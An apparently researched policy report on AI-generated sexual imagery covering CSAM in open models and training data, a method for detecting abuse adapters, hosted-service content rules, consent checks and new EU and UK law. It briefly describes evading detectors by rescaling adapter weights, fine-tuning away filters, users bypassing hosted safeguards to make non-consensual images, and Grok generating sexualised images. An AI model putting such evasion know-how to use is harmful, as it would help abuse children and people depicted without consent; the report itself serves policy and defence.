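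Dark-web forums attract careful offenders, however, and are a poor guide to everyone else. In South Korea's deepfake crisis of 2024, more than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. A boy who wants to humiliate a classmate is unlikely to install a model and train an adapter if an app will make the image for him. Hosted services have also produced such material. Grok made an estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days, nearly three times the IWF's total for AI-generated material in 2025, although the estimate used a much broader definition than the law does. In January 2026 the IWF found 16 pictures that an offender claimed to have made with Grok, three of which were illegal in the UK, but it couldn't verify the claim.

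Each of the main data sources is biased towards one kind of tool. Companies can report only what they can see, so CyberTipline figures will include many more attempts on hosted services than on private computers. IWF analysts who read dark-web forums will mostly find people who use open models. Neither source can show what share of all AI abuse images comes from open models, though the forums leave little doubt that the most committed offenders prefer them.

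### The abuse images in LAION-5B

Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, a list of over five billion web addresses of images, with captions. Each developer who uses the list downloads the pictures themselves. LAION's volunteers had gathered the addresses automatically, so nobody had looked at most of the pictures.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory showed that the list linked to abuse images. Because he couldn't lawfully browse for them, he used the scores that LAION's software had given each picture to select those most likely to be sexual, then compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. He found more than 3,000 suspected entries, and outside specialists confirmed about 1,000 of them. The method undercounted abuse images because it missed those that no hotline had catalogued and those that had since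 disappeared from the web.

LAION took the list offline within days. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, having removed 2,236 addresses that matched records from the IWF, its Canadian counterpart and Stanford. These were fewer than one in two million of the list's entries. Removing them was worthwhile because every developer who used the old list was downloading pictures of children's abuse. But it probably did little to reduce what future models can make, because the cleaned list still links to many lawful pictures of children and of adult sexual content, which a model can combine.

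Models trained on the old list remain in use, partly because ordinary users who switched to a newer one would lose most of the adapters made for the old model and might need a better computer. Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users soon uploaded their own copies. Offenders use the model too, and researchers who studied CSAM adapters in 2026 were able to test 18 made for version 1.5.

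### What each approach can do

| Stage | Developer that hosts its model | Developer that publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the training data | Can retrain or replace the model if abuse images turn up later | Can improve only the next release |
| Keep children and sexual content apart in training | Can back up an imperfect filter with checks on requests and pictures | Has only the filter, which fine-tuning can undo |
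| Test | Can learn from attempted misuse after launch | Has to predict what users will add to the model |
| Detect | Can check each request and finished picture | Relies on model-sharing sites, social networks and hotlines |
| Report | Can give NCMEC the picture and details of the account | Usually has nothing to report |
| Withdraw | Can shut the model down for everyone | Can remove its own copy |

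A developer that publishes weights is at a disadvantage in every row, though the disadvantage is smallest in the first row. Either kind of developer can search a training set for known abuse images before training, and neither has a good excuse for not doing so.

Under the second row, an open developer must choose between removing images of children and removing sexual content from the training data, and either choice makes the model less useful to some people. A host could avoid the choice by running one model without sexual content for general use and another, trained without images of children, for adults. Publishing both models would be less safe because people often merge the weights of related models to combine their abilities, and someone who had both might be able to restore the combination the developer tried to prevent.

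A company that hosts an image model can report users who ask for sexual images of children, an advantage with no real equivalent for published weights. Someone who asks for these images may also be abusing a child, and a report with a name or payment record gives the police somewhere to start. A filter built into published weights may hinder the same person without alerting anyone.

### What companies promised

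In April 2024 Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, announced that ten companies had adopted principles called Safety by Design. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The companies promised to keep abuse images out of their training data and report those they found, to test their models throughout development, and to assess models for child-safety risks before releasing or hosting them. They also promised to keep their services from spreading tools built for abuse, and to publish their progress.

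The principles are unusual in covering both hosted and openly released models. OpenAI mostly hosts its models, Stability AI publishes weights, and Civitai distributes other people's adapters. But the principles are voluntary, and outsiders rely largely on the companies' own accounts of their progress.

To its credit, Civitai has disclosed the most embarrassing details, including that it does not test uploaded models. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Civitai uses a form of unlearning to stop its own image generator from making CSAM, but still depends on users or outsiders to report harmful models. Two years after signing, the company had a safeguard for images made on its servers but no comparable one for the models people downloaded.

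OpenAI has published much about the filters and classifiers on its hosted image service. If press accounts are right, Amazon's reports to NCMEC show that it searched its training data on a large scale, but not where the images came from. Stability AI released the video model Stable Virtual Camera almost a year after signing, and Kamachee and colleagues found no mention in its technical report of filtering or testing for sexual content. The company may have done both and described them elsewhere, but an outsider could not tell from the technical report, the obvious place to look, whether it had kept its promise for that model.

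The promises also don't bind developers who never made them. Alibaba, whose Wan became the most popular open model for NSFW video, was not among the first ten to make them. The IWF wants governments to make safety by design compulsory. In a poll it published with its March report, 82% of UK adults agreed that the government must ensure "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. The wording probably raised that figure, since few people would oppose safe design.

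### Testing a model without making the images

The promise to test models is the hardest to keep. Developers normally find out whether a model can do something dangerous by asking it to. But Suriyakumar and colleagues explain that in the United States and some other countries, trying to generate CSAM is illegal whatever the purpose, even if the attempt fails. A safety team that tested a model for this in the usual way could therefore be breaking the law.

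One lawful but weak alternative is for developers to check separately whether a model draws children and whether it draws adult sexual content, then assume that it can combine them. Nearly every general model trained on unfiltered web pictures would fail that test, so the test can't distinguish an ordinary model from one that somebody has specialised for abuse. The UK government has moved to let designated bodies test models, and the IWF has offered to do this work. That would help with important releases, but a few authorised testers can't examine every adapter that people upload. Civitai has reported that its users alone trained hundreds of thousands in a month.

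In April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn posted a paper on Gaussian probing, a test that examines LoRA adapters without producing any pictures. The test is named after the bell-shaped distribution from which it draws random numbers.

1. The tester loads a base model with the adapter attached.
2. The tester feeds it random noise, which is the normal starting point for a diffusion model, but gives it no prompt.
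3. As the model processes the noise, software records the numbers inside certain layers. It never converts the result into a picture.
4. The software averages these numbers over all the processing steps and many samples of noise. This average is the adapter's signature.
5. A simple classifier compares the signature with those of adapters whose purpose is already known.

If *H*(*t*, *j*) is the list of numbers recorded at step *t* for noise sample *j*, with *T* steps and *m* samples, then

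signature = (1/*mT*) × the sum of *H*(*t*, *j*) over all steps and samples

The idea is that fine-tuning on similar content should shift a model's internal responses in similar ways, and that these shifts are visible even when no one prompts the model for an image. Random noise is useful because it doesn't depend on how the maker trained the adapter.

A classifier can easily give correct results by relying on an unreliable signal. The researchers collected adapters for SDXL from Civitai and found that those for adult content tended to be larger than the others and to change the base model more. A rival classifier that used the adapters' weights directly as input relied partly on this difference. An offender could defeat it by scaling down the weights.

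To test this, the researchers rescaled the adapters to the same size. They scored each classifier by how often it would rank a random adult adapter above a random harmless one; guessing would score 50%. The rival method's score fell from 92% to 83%, while Gaussian probing's rose from 92% to 94%.

To test whether the classifiers recognised sexual content or merely the collection of pictures behind an adapter, they trained about 2,000 adapters of their own, half on harmless pictures and half on adult ones. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux, Gaussian probing easily separated harmless collections from adult ones but could barely tell two harmless collections apart, as intended. The result for SDXL was less clear. The rival method did better on unfamiliar collections for two of the three base models, so Gaussian probing's main advantage is that it is harder to fool.

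Authorised organisations, not the researchers, held the CSAM adapters throughout, and the paper doesn't disclose where the adapters came from. The table gives each result with the lowest true detection rate compatible with it at 95% confidence.

| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Detected | Lowest compatible rate | Harmless adapters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 85% | under 1% |
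| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 92% | under 1% |
| Flux | 74 | 74 | 96% | 4.21% |

The method detected every CSAM adapter but also flagged some adapters that had nothing to do with abuse, so the "100 percent accuracy" WebWire reports is actually its recall. The higher error rate for Flux may be partly due to the researchers using only 4 noise samples for that model, compared with 512 for the others.

The method also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult-content adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some of these may have been trained on CSAM. This is plausible, since Wagner and Cetinic found captions suggesting sexualised minors in some of Civitai's popular adapters. But the explanation also favours the method, because it counts apparent false alarms as correct detections, and the researchers had no way to check it.

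The perfect score may not carry over to new adapters. If a few people made most of the 126 CSAM adapters, the classifier may have learned to recognise their habits. The researchers tested for this problem with adult content but don't report the same test for CSAM, perhaps because they had so few examples. They present the results as evidence that the signatures differ, not as proof that detection would be near-perfect in practice.

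False alarms would be a bigger problem on a real site. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of 100,000 new adapters is specialised for CSAM. The method would find all 100 if its recall held up. At an error rate of 1%, it would also flag about 1,000 others, so only 9% of its flags would be right. At Flux's 4.21%, the share would be about 2%. A trained reviewer can check a flagged image by looking at it, but the obvious way to check an adapter is to generate a picture, which the law forbids. Staff would have to rely on clues such as the uploader's history and the captions left in the file, or hold back the adapter without knowing whether the flag was right. Holding back 1,000 lawful files to stop 100 of these seems reasonable, especially if uploaders can appeal.

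A second method, described in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), examines an adapter's weights without running the model. It extracts the main directions in which the weights change the base model, which can reveal the subject of the training pictures. It needs no graphics processor, so even a small site could afford it. Multiplying the weights by a constant doesn't alter those directions, so the rescaling that weakened the earlier weight-based classifier shouldn't work here, though offenders may find better tricks. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask anyone who finds a way round their own method to tell them privately first, because organisations may begin using that method with Thorn.

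Such tools would be most useful to a site like Civitai, which could screen an adapter before anyone downloads it, rather than wait for a report. The police could also use them on seized computers. They won't stop offenders from exchanging files on forums whose operators don't want to screen them.

The tests are also designed to find only adapters trained directly on abuse images. Gaussian probing may miss a user who combines two harmless-looking adapters, or merges whole models, to get the same result. Some offenders no longer need an adapter, since the newest open models can work from a single photograph. A site or regulator would have to test those base models, and Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether anyone can do that without generating an image.

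## Sexual content for consenting adults

An NSFW filter treats three kinds of adult content alike. Fictional content shows or describes people who don't exist. Consensual content shows a real person who agreed to it, such as a performer using AI to make more pictures of herself. NCII shows a real person who didn't agree. Fictional and consensual content are lawful in many countries, while NCII is a form of sexual abuse.

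Even researchers who distinguish between kinds of AI pornography tend to leave out material depicting real performers who agreed to it. In *Experiences with AI-Generated Pornography*, Döring, Le and Miller separate wholly fictional material from deepfakes, which they describe as non-consensual, so this material fits neither group. According to Sex and Psychology, a literature review found that nearly all studies of AI pornography dealt only with non-consensual deepfakes, so much less is known about lawful use.

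### Why a filter can't separate them

All three kinds require a model that can draw naked bodies convincingly. Consensual images and NCII also require it to reproduce a particular person. If a performer trains an adapter on 30 photographs of herself, and a former partner trains one on the same photographs, they get nearly the same file. The two cases differ in whether she agreed, which nobody can tell from the pictures or the weights. The file would also stay the same if she agreed to one image but not another, or changed her mind a year later.

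The tools overlap just as much. Daffalla and colleagues point out that "undress" features use inpainting, in which a model fills in part of a picture, and that Photoshop offers the same technique under the name "generative fill".

It can be hard to tell whether sexual content is fictional. Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, interviewed a man whose friend had trained an adapter on pictures of people he knew and made sexual images of them as anime characters. A filter would probably classify the images as cartoons, but the people depicted might well recognise themselves.

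Moderation systems differ on what counts as NSFW. Ghosh and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation model on the sample images from 4,704 paid requests on Civitai and compared the results with the site's own ratings. The two differed on 23% of the requests, or 16% if Civitai's R rating counted as safe. Some of the differences may be about violence, which both systems also rate.

### What hosted services allow

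The simplest policy for a host is to ban all sexual content, because it then never has to ask about consent. Google's Gemini has both a policy and technical safeguards against sexual content, according to Daffalla and colleagues (May 2026). Midjourney has long told users in its guidelines to avoid nudity and sexual imagery. A ban also protects the company, so a host can have good commercial reasons to refuse even a story that harms nobody. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals.

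xAI has been much more permissive. By October 2025 it offered erotica through an animated companion and had a "spicy" video generator, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* (2025) noted. In March 2026, two months after xAI restricted edits that undress people, TechSpot still described Grok as famous for its Spicy mode and looser guardrails. Restricting sexual edits of real people doesn't require a host to ban sexual content in general.

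Smaller hosts openly cater to this demand. *AI-generated pornography opens new doors* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of websites that generate pornography, most of which offered highly customisable, interactive content. An adult whom Google refuses can therefore use one of these sites instead of installing a model at home.

OpenAI has tried a compromise in which only people who prove their age can get adult content. In February 2025 it relaxed its Model Spec to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts, as part of a move away from "AI paternalism", Fortune (2025) reports. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT that would offer erotica to verified adults. OpenAI delayed it twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff,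 investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

The reported objections were about effects on users and had little to do with NCII, so they would apply even if every character were invented. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* relays concerns that a sexual chatbot could encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual material. OpenAI wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

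At the start of December 2026, ChatGPT had no adult mode and no public date for one. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the existing limits on erotic content still applied. Adults can turn off a setting that makes ChatGPT more cautious about sensitive content, including sexual or romantic roleplay. But OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late November, says the setting "does not create a separate mode". A reply to *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum asking for an adult mode, adds that turning the setting off doesn't guarantee every kind of output.

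The users who made that request wanted to continue long stories in which characters had become lovers. They supported strict rules on minors and non-consensual material. One user cared more about predictable rules than looser ones, because ChatGPT might accept a scene and later refuse a similar one. If a rule allows erotica "in appropriate contexts", such a writer can't easily tell where a story will have to stop.

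### Age checks

OpenAI did introduce the age checks that an adult mode would need. In January 2026 it began rolling out software that predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can upload an identity document or send a selfie to Persona, a verification company, according to The Independent. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that the prediction can change over time, so an account may move to the teenage version even after its owner has used the adult one.

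OpenAI's software will mistake some minors for adults and some adults for minors. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the software recognises 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. Ten minors would keep adult access, and 45 adults would have to prove their age. A host that wants to miss fewer minors usually has to ask more adults for proof.

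Age checks are more intrusive when the content is sexual. Someone willing to show a passport to open a bank account may not want it linked to a record of their fantasies, even through a contractor. People who have stigmatised interests, or who live where the law is hostile to them, have the most to lose from a leak.

Identifying teenagers also helps only if the version they are given works. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that Common Sense Media found ChatGPT for Teens' guardrails were not working as promised.

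An age check protects children from seeing adult content, but it doesn't protect the people depicted in it. An adult who passes the check can still upload a photograph of a colleague and generate a sexual image without that colleague's consent.

### AI Dungeon and private stories

In 2021, players of the text game AI Dungeon reacted badly when its developer, Latitude, began policing their private fiction. Players typed what their characters did, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 continued the story. That April, after OpenAI raised concerns about sexual stories involving children, Latitude introduced a filter to stop such stories.

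Players complained that the filter also flagged innocent text, including a mention of an "8-year-old laptop". They were angrier to learn that staff might read private stories it flagged. Few people would defend the stories Latitude wanted to stop, but many players had used the game for adult fiction they never meant anyone to see, and a stranger might now read it because of a false alarm.

Flags for rare content are often wrong, so much of what reviewers read may be lawful. Reading someone's sexual fantasies is a serious intrusion, much more so than looking at their holiday photo, and the prospect of review may deter people from writing things they have a right to write.

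### Who makes this content, and why

A person who runs a model at home avoids the filters, age checks and reviewers. To learn who wants this and why, Mink and colleagues interviewed 28 adults who make sexual content with AI, for an average of 73 minutes, between April and August 2025. The participants lived in 13 countries. Eighteen were men, and eight described themselves as queer. Eleven had coding experience, eight worked in the technology industry, and three had worked in the sex industry.

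The researchers recruited most of them from an online community that forbids sharing NCII. Its active members probably view AI sexual content more favorably than most people and spend more time on it. One participant described downloading perhaps 200 gigabytes of models and then making only one to three images a day. The interviews are good evidence of the range of reasons people have, but not of how common each reason is.

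Participants' methods depended on the medium. Of the 22 who made images, 16 had built their own systems, typically from open models, adapters and editing software. Of the 17 who made text, 12 had eventually turned to general-purpose services and used them in violation of their rules. Six of those 12 had started with services designed for sexual content and then switched, presumably because the big companies' models wrote better. Bans on sexual content in hosted text models therefore seem fairly easy to get around, at least for enthusiasts, while people who want images have more reason to use open weights.

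Participants valued local models for privacy and control. One said that privacy was the "number one concern" for many of his friends. Another belonged to a group of gay men who found that existing tools drew women's bodies much better than men's and set out to fix this themselves. They could do this because they had the model weights. On a hosted service, they would have had to persuade the company that the work was worth doing.

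Sexual satisfaction was a common motive, especially for people whose tastes are hard to satisfy elsewhere, but many gave other reasons. One participant had used roleplay to explore questions about their gender. A disabled artist who once depended on volunteers could now make erotic art alone. Some enjoyed the technical challenge so much that they forgot about the sexual content. Others wanted money, friends who shared their interests, or the satisfaction of defying a company's rules. One participant looked for NSFW communities because ChatGPT's filters interfered with their stories and poetry.

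Three of the 28 also disclosed making NCII, although none had said so in the screening survey. One had bypassed the safeguards of ready-made services to depict a politician and a celebrity. Another used undressing apps and trained an adapter to depict a celebrity. The third trained an adapter for a client who had supplied pictures of a stranger, and never asked what the client did with it. These figures can't be used to estimate how many creators are abusers, because the sample wasn't random and people have strong reasons to hide abuse. The disclosures do show that a community's rule against sharing NCII doesn't keep out people who make it.

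Several participants set limits. Two refused commissions for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), including one request for sexual images of a client's relative. After an interview, a community moderator considerably strengthened the group's rules against non-consensual content. This is mildly encouraging for community self-regulation, but a conversation with outside researchers prompted the change.

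### Whether to permit it

The simplest argument for allowing sexual content is that sex is an ordinary subject of fiction and art. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that over a quarter of the fiction prompts it examined were sexually explicit, and describes this as an underestimate. A model that refuses all such requests fails many of the people who use it to write.

When there are plenty of alternatives, it is persuasive to reply that no company has to supply everything and a refused user can go elsewhere. The reply is weaker when several large hosts have the same rule, or when payment companies put pressure on the remaining sites. Developers of open models also respond to users, as the backlash against Stable Diffusion 2 showed, so a ban by the largest hosts may push demand towards models with no controls.

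Mink and colleagues cite earlier research in which queer artists found that safety measures restricted their work and how they could represent themselves. *World Simulator* (2026) uses queer erotica to criticise video models whose makers promise to simulate the world. Even if a host applies the same rule to everyone, a ban on sexual content places a greater burden on people whose identity mainstream culture already treats as sexual. Automated filters may also apply the ban unevenly.

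Allowing models to generate sexual content could both help and harm sex workers. One of the two sex workers in the study wanted AI pictures of herself to avoid paying a photographer, although the tools she tried couldn't depict her accurately. A pregnant sex worker had commissioned another participant, apparently to get pregnancy-themed pictures she could sell after giving birth. But the technology also lets strangers compete with performers by selling pictures of invented people, so allowing this content could leave many performers worse off.

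The first argument for limits is that developers taught models to draw sexual images partly by scraping pictures from the internet without asking the people in them. Some of those pictures were non-consensual intimate images (NCII), and others were the unpaid work of performers. Even an image of a fictional person can therefore come from a model trained on pictures of real people who never agreed to it.

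Mink and colleagues propose collecting training images with consent and payment, rather than banning the results. This would deal with the objection for future models, if a developer were willing to pay, but it can't help people whose pictures were used to train models whose weights are already published. The problem also extends beyond sexual output, since models learn from scraped pictures of every kind, though most people would mind more about the use of a private nude than a holiday photo.

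Culture Reframed, which campaigns against pornography's influence, argues that AI pornography objectifies and dehumanises women and makes violent material possible. Mink and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found limited evidence of consistent harm from pornography in general. This only partly answers the objection, because users can now specify scenes that few performers would agree to. Mink and colleagues also want more research on the effects.

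There is better evidence for the worry that demand for lawful content spills over into abuse. One participant who built a tool for AI sexual images said its most requested feature was undressing people in uploaded photos, which is consistent with the requests AI Forensics recorded on its Spaces. Kamachee and colleagues assume that NSFW use is a fair guide to NCII use. If so, making a model worse at sexual content should also reduce abuse.

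But two uses can grow together without one causing the other, since a model that draws bodies well will attract both novelists and abusers. Mink and colleagues fear that broad bans could do harm by driving lawful creators to worse communities, such as 4chan. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that ordinary people, rather than celebrities, made up 56% of the targets on one 4chan board where users request sexual fakes. The fear is reasonable, but Mink and colleagues have no figures on how many people a ban would move, or how many of those would start making NCII. An open and friendly community may also do harm, by teaching beginners skills that some of them will misuse.

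### Checking the consent of the person depicted

If a service could verify consent, it could allow consensual images and still refuse non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The weakest check is to ask the user. Asking deters people who are careless about consent, but anyone willing to make NCII will presumably also lie about having consent.

A live face check is stronger. The user takes a selfie, and software compares it with the person in the uploaded photo. This works for a performer who wants pictures of herself, but not for a photographer whose model is elsewhere, unless the model also takes part in the check. A determined abuser might fool it with fake video. It also can't detect coercion, such as when a violent partner is in the room with the user.

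It is much harder to check that a realistic picture shows nobody real. The software can confirm that a user matches a photo with one comparison, but to rule out a real person it has to compare the face with everyone who might object. With a false-match rate of one in a million and a database of 10 million people, an invented face would produce about ten false matches on average and, if the comparisons are independent, would almost never pass. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but miss more real people. The database would also be a serious privacy risk, and anyone missing from it would get no protection.

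The signed consent forms that Hawkins and colleagues suggest for models of real people would cover cases that a selfie can't. But forms can be forged, and a site could also accept a genuine contract from a performer who never wanted the images. A sex worker told Mink and colleagues that mainstream companies had slipped AI rights to performers' likenesses into their contracts.

A host can check that the person depicted consents to each picture, and stop when they withdraw consent. A model-sharing site can check only before it accepts an adapter, so the person can't approve or refuse the images others later make with it.

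A host that wants to offer only fictional content can take the simpler step of blocking photo uploads, as does the developer whose users kept asking for an undressing feature. This prevents users from making sexual images from a classmate's photo, but it also excludes a performer who wants to make them from her own. Users can still request a celebrity whose face the model can already generate, so the host also has to block famous names and check the results.

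## Who is legally responsible

Since 2 December 2026, a company that offers Europeans a tool for making realistic intimate images of real people has needed a reliable way to collect and prove those people's consent. Earlier laws on fake sexual images mostly applied to whoever shared them. Legislators have begun to extend responsibility to the people and companies that made the images possible, from the maker of an adapter to the developer of the base model. They have extended it much further for some of these than for others.

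### People who make or share the pictures

The law is clearest about sharing intimate images without consent. The EU's directive on violence against women makes this a crime, including when the images are deepfakes, as EUbusiness reported when the directive entered into force. Member states have until June 2027 to write it into national law. The American Take It Down Act also covers AI-generated images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted.

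Neither law does much about someone who generates intimate images of a colleague and keeps them private. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by making it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create it. But the police will seldom learn about an image that never leaves the computer it was made on.

The new EU ban probably doesn't apply to private users either, although *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) says it covers anyone who uses an app to make fake nudes. The ban on use applies only to a "deployer", and the EU's AI Act defines that term to exclude personal, non-professional use. The term covers a business that sells fake nudes, but probably not a teenager who makes one of a classmate at home. The teenager would have to answer under criminal law instead.

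### The EU ban

The ban was a late addition to a law meant to simplify the AI Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include it. The Council, which represents national governments, introduced it in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed its own version at the same time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the final text, dated 8 July, and the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December.

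It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate CSAM, for which consent is irrelevant. A company or person that supplies such a system, called a provider, breaks the ban in either of two cases:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make this material.
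2. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require "significant technical modification", and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

Apps that advertise undressing fall under the first case, and general image generators under the second. The second case matters more when deciding whether to host a model or publish it.

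The part of the ban that protects adults is narrower than most definitions of NCII, as some examples show.

| Picture made without the person's consent | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A realistic nude of a colleague | Yes |
| A realistic picture of the same colleague in a bikini | No, unless it exposes intimate parts or shows explicit activity |
| A cartoonish nude of the colleague | No |
| A genuine nude photograph that someone has sharpened or given a new background | No |
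| A genuine nude photograph altered to show a sexual act | Yes |

Much of what Grok produced around New Year 2026 might therefore fall outside the ban, since the estimate of 3 million sexualised images included people in swimwear and underwear. The anime pictures that one man's friend made of people they knew probably would too. These limits allow satire, fashion and art, but they give no remedy to a woman humiliated by a fake that shows her almost nude.

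A violation can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities are the main enforcers, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). In Germany, the enforcer is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) cites a report that the agency has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties.

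The European Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises the largest hosts. Under the European Union's regulation, the office has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It has similar powers over AI built into very large platforms. The office would therefore supervise a service like Grok on X, while national authorities would have to deal with the small, often anonymous providers who are hardest to find.

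### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

The regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, list measures that can count as safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

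Under this standard, a provider doesn't automatically break the ban when its safeguards fail, but it has to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Even OpenAI's checks let a few forbidden pictures through in its own test, and Köver notes that people can get around the blocks at both OpenAI and Google. A provider whose service undresses someone in a picture after one plain request would find it much harder to argue that its safeguards were adequate.

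A provider required to show that its safeguards against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are effective needs to test them, but trying to generate CSAM can itself be a crime. The European Union's regulation allows red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but only where national law gives them a defence. In a country without such a defence, a developer has to show that its safeguards work by some means other than trying to generate CSAM.

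Companies also have to comply before they have final guidance. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices date from February 2025 and don't cover the new bans. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that a consultation on draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027.

### Published weights and adapters

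The AI Act's list of prohibited practices still applies to developers who publish their models' weights, even though the Act exempts many open-source systems from its other duties.

It is less clear whether a bare file of weights counts as an AI system. The AI Act treats a model as a component, which becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes weights with a program for running them is closer to supplying a system than one that publishes the weights alone. The recitals on how providers should correct misuse mention open-source releases, so legislators evidently expected the ban to cover at least some of those releases.

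For a model that the ban covers, whether the developer needs safeguards depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". The developer needs them if a published image-editing model will undress a person in a photograph on request without modification. The answer is less clear if the developer filtered the training data so well that the model can't draw a convincing nude until someone loads an adapter. Training that adapter is arguably a significant modification, but loading one that somebody else trained takes almost no skill, and an authority could reasonably decide either way.

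A removable filter is probably not enough on its own. Under the recitals, providers should consider foreseeable ways around a safeguard that don't require significant modification, and switching off a filter is highly foreseeable. This gives open developers a legal reason to do more before release. The recitals set lower expectations after release, because corrective measures have to be reasonable given how the developer distributed the system.

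Köver reports that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result, which counts as a new system. The new paragraphs of the AI Act don't state this rule directly, though the test of significant modification has a similar effect. The rule seems fair to the original developer but is less useful to victims, because the person liable may be an anonymous hobbyist. A hobbyist may also fall outside the ban, since the AI Act's definition of placing a system on the market requires a commercial activity, though the product itself can be free.

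The UK has addressed adapters for CSAM more directly. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, set out an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. Because the offence depends on what the file was made or adapted for, it would cover an adapter trained on abuse images, whether or not its maker ran a business, but not a general base model that offenders misuse. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let ministers authorise developers and child-safety organisations to test models. This would give the IWF and others the legal protection that testers in many countries lack.

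In December 2025 the UK government also announced plans to ban the creation and supply of undressing tools. The purpose of these tools is harder to prove than that of a CSAM adapter, because ordinary photo editors use the same technique. Purpose is easier to prove when the seller advertises undressing than when the seller advertises "clothes changing."

None of these laws can do much about weights already in circulation. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the EU ban, said it would stop the abuse "at source", according to Kitson. The ban can do that for commercial apps, but not for someone who downloaded Stable Diffusion in 2022 and has the model on their own computer.

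### Sites that host other people's models

A model-sharing site does not develop the files it stores and usually does not use them, and the EU ban has no separate rule for such sites. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) relays the argument that a ban on undressing apps will miss the point because the tools behind them are available on Hugging Face. This is only partly right, because the ban covers AI systems of every kind, including Spaces, the apps that run on Hugging Face's servers. But the provider of a Space is probably the user who created it, not Hugging Face.

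Sites do have duties under other laws. The EU's Digital Services Act generally protects a host from liability for what its users upload, but a host that learns of illegal content and doesn't act quickly can lose that protection. Hugging Face could therefore face legal risk if it did nothing about a clear complaint that a Space breaks the new ban. The Act gives the company less reason to look for such Spaces itself.

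On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the same act to demand information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. Stanciuc reports that they must explain how undressing apps reach people through their services and what they have done about it. Hugging Face was not among the four. App stores are a sensible place to start, since most of the face-swapping apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested there had no technical protection. But these requests won't affect someone who goes straight to a Hugging Face Space.

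American and British rules for platforms mostly concern finished pictures. Under the Take It Down Act, a woman can have a fake nude removed from a social network, but she probably can't use the same process to remove an adapter that reproduces her face, because the adapter is not a picture. The UK regulator Ofcom has proposed that certain platforms use hash matching to find illegal intimate images, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery*. Hash matching wouldn't catch new images, which anyone with an adapter can keep making.

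AI Forensics' audit of Hugging Face in July 2026 brought official responses within two days. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported on 30 July that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the matter to the European Commission, the police's reporting service Pharos and the media and internet regulator Arcom. The ban didn't yet apply, so those authorities would have had to rely on older laws. They now have a further basis for action if such Spaces are still running.

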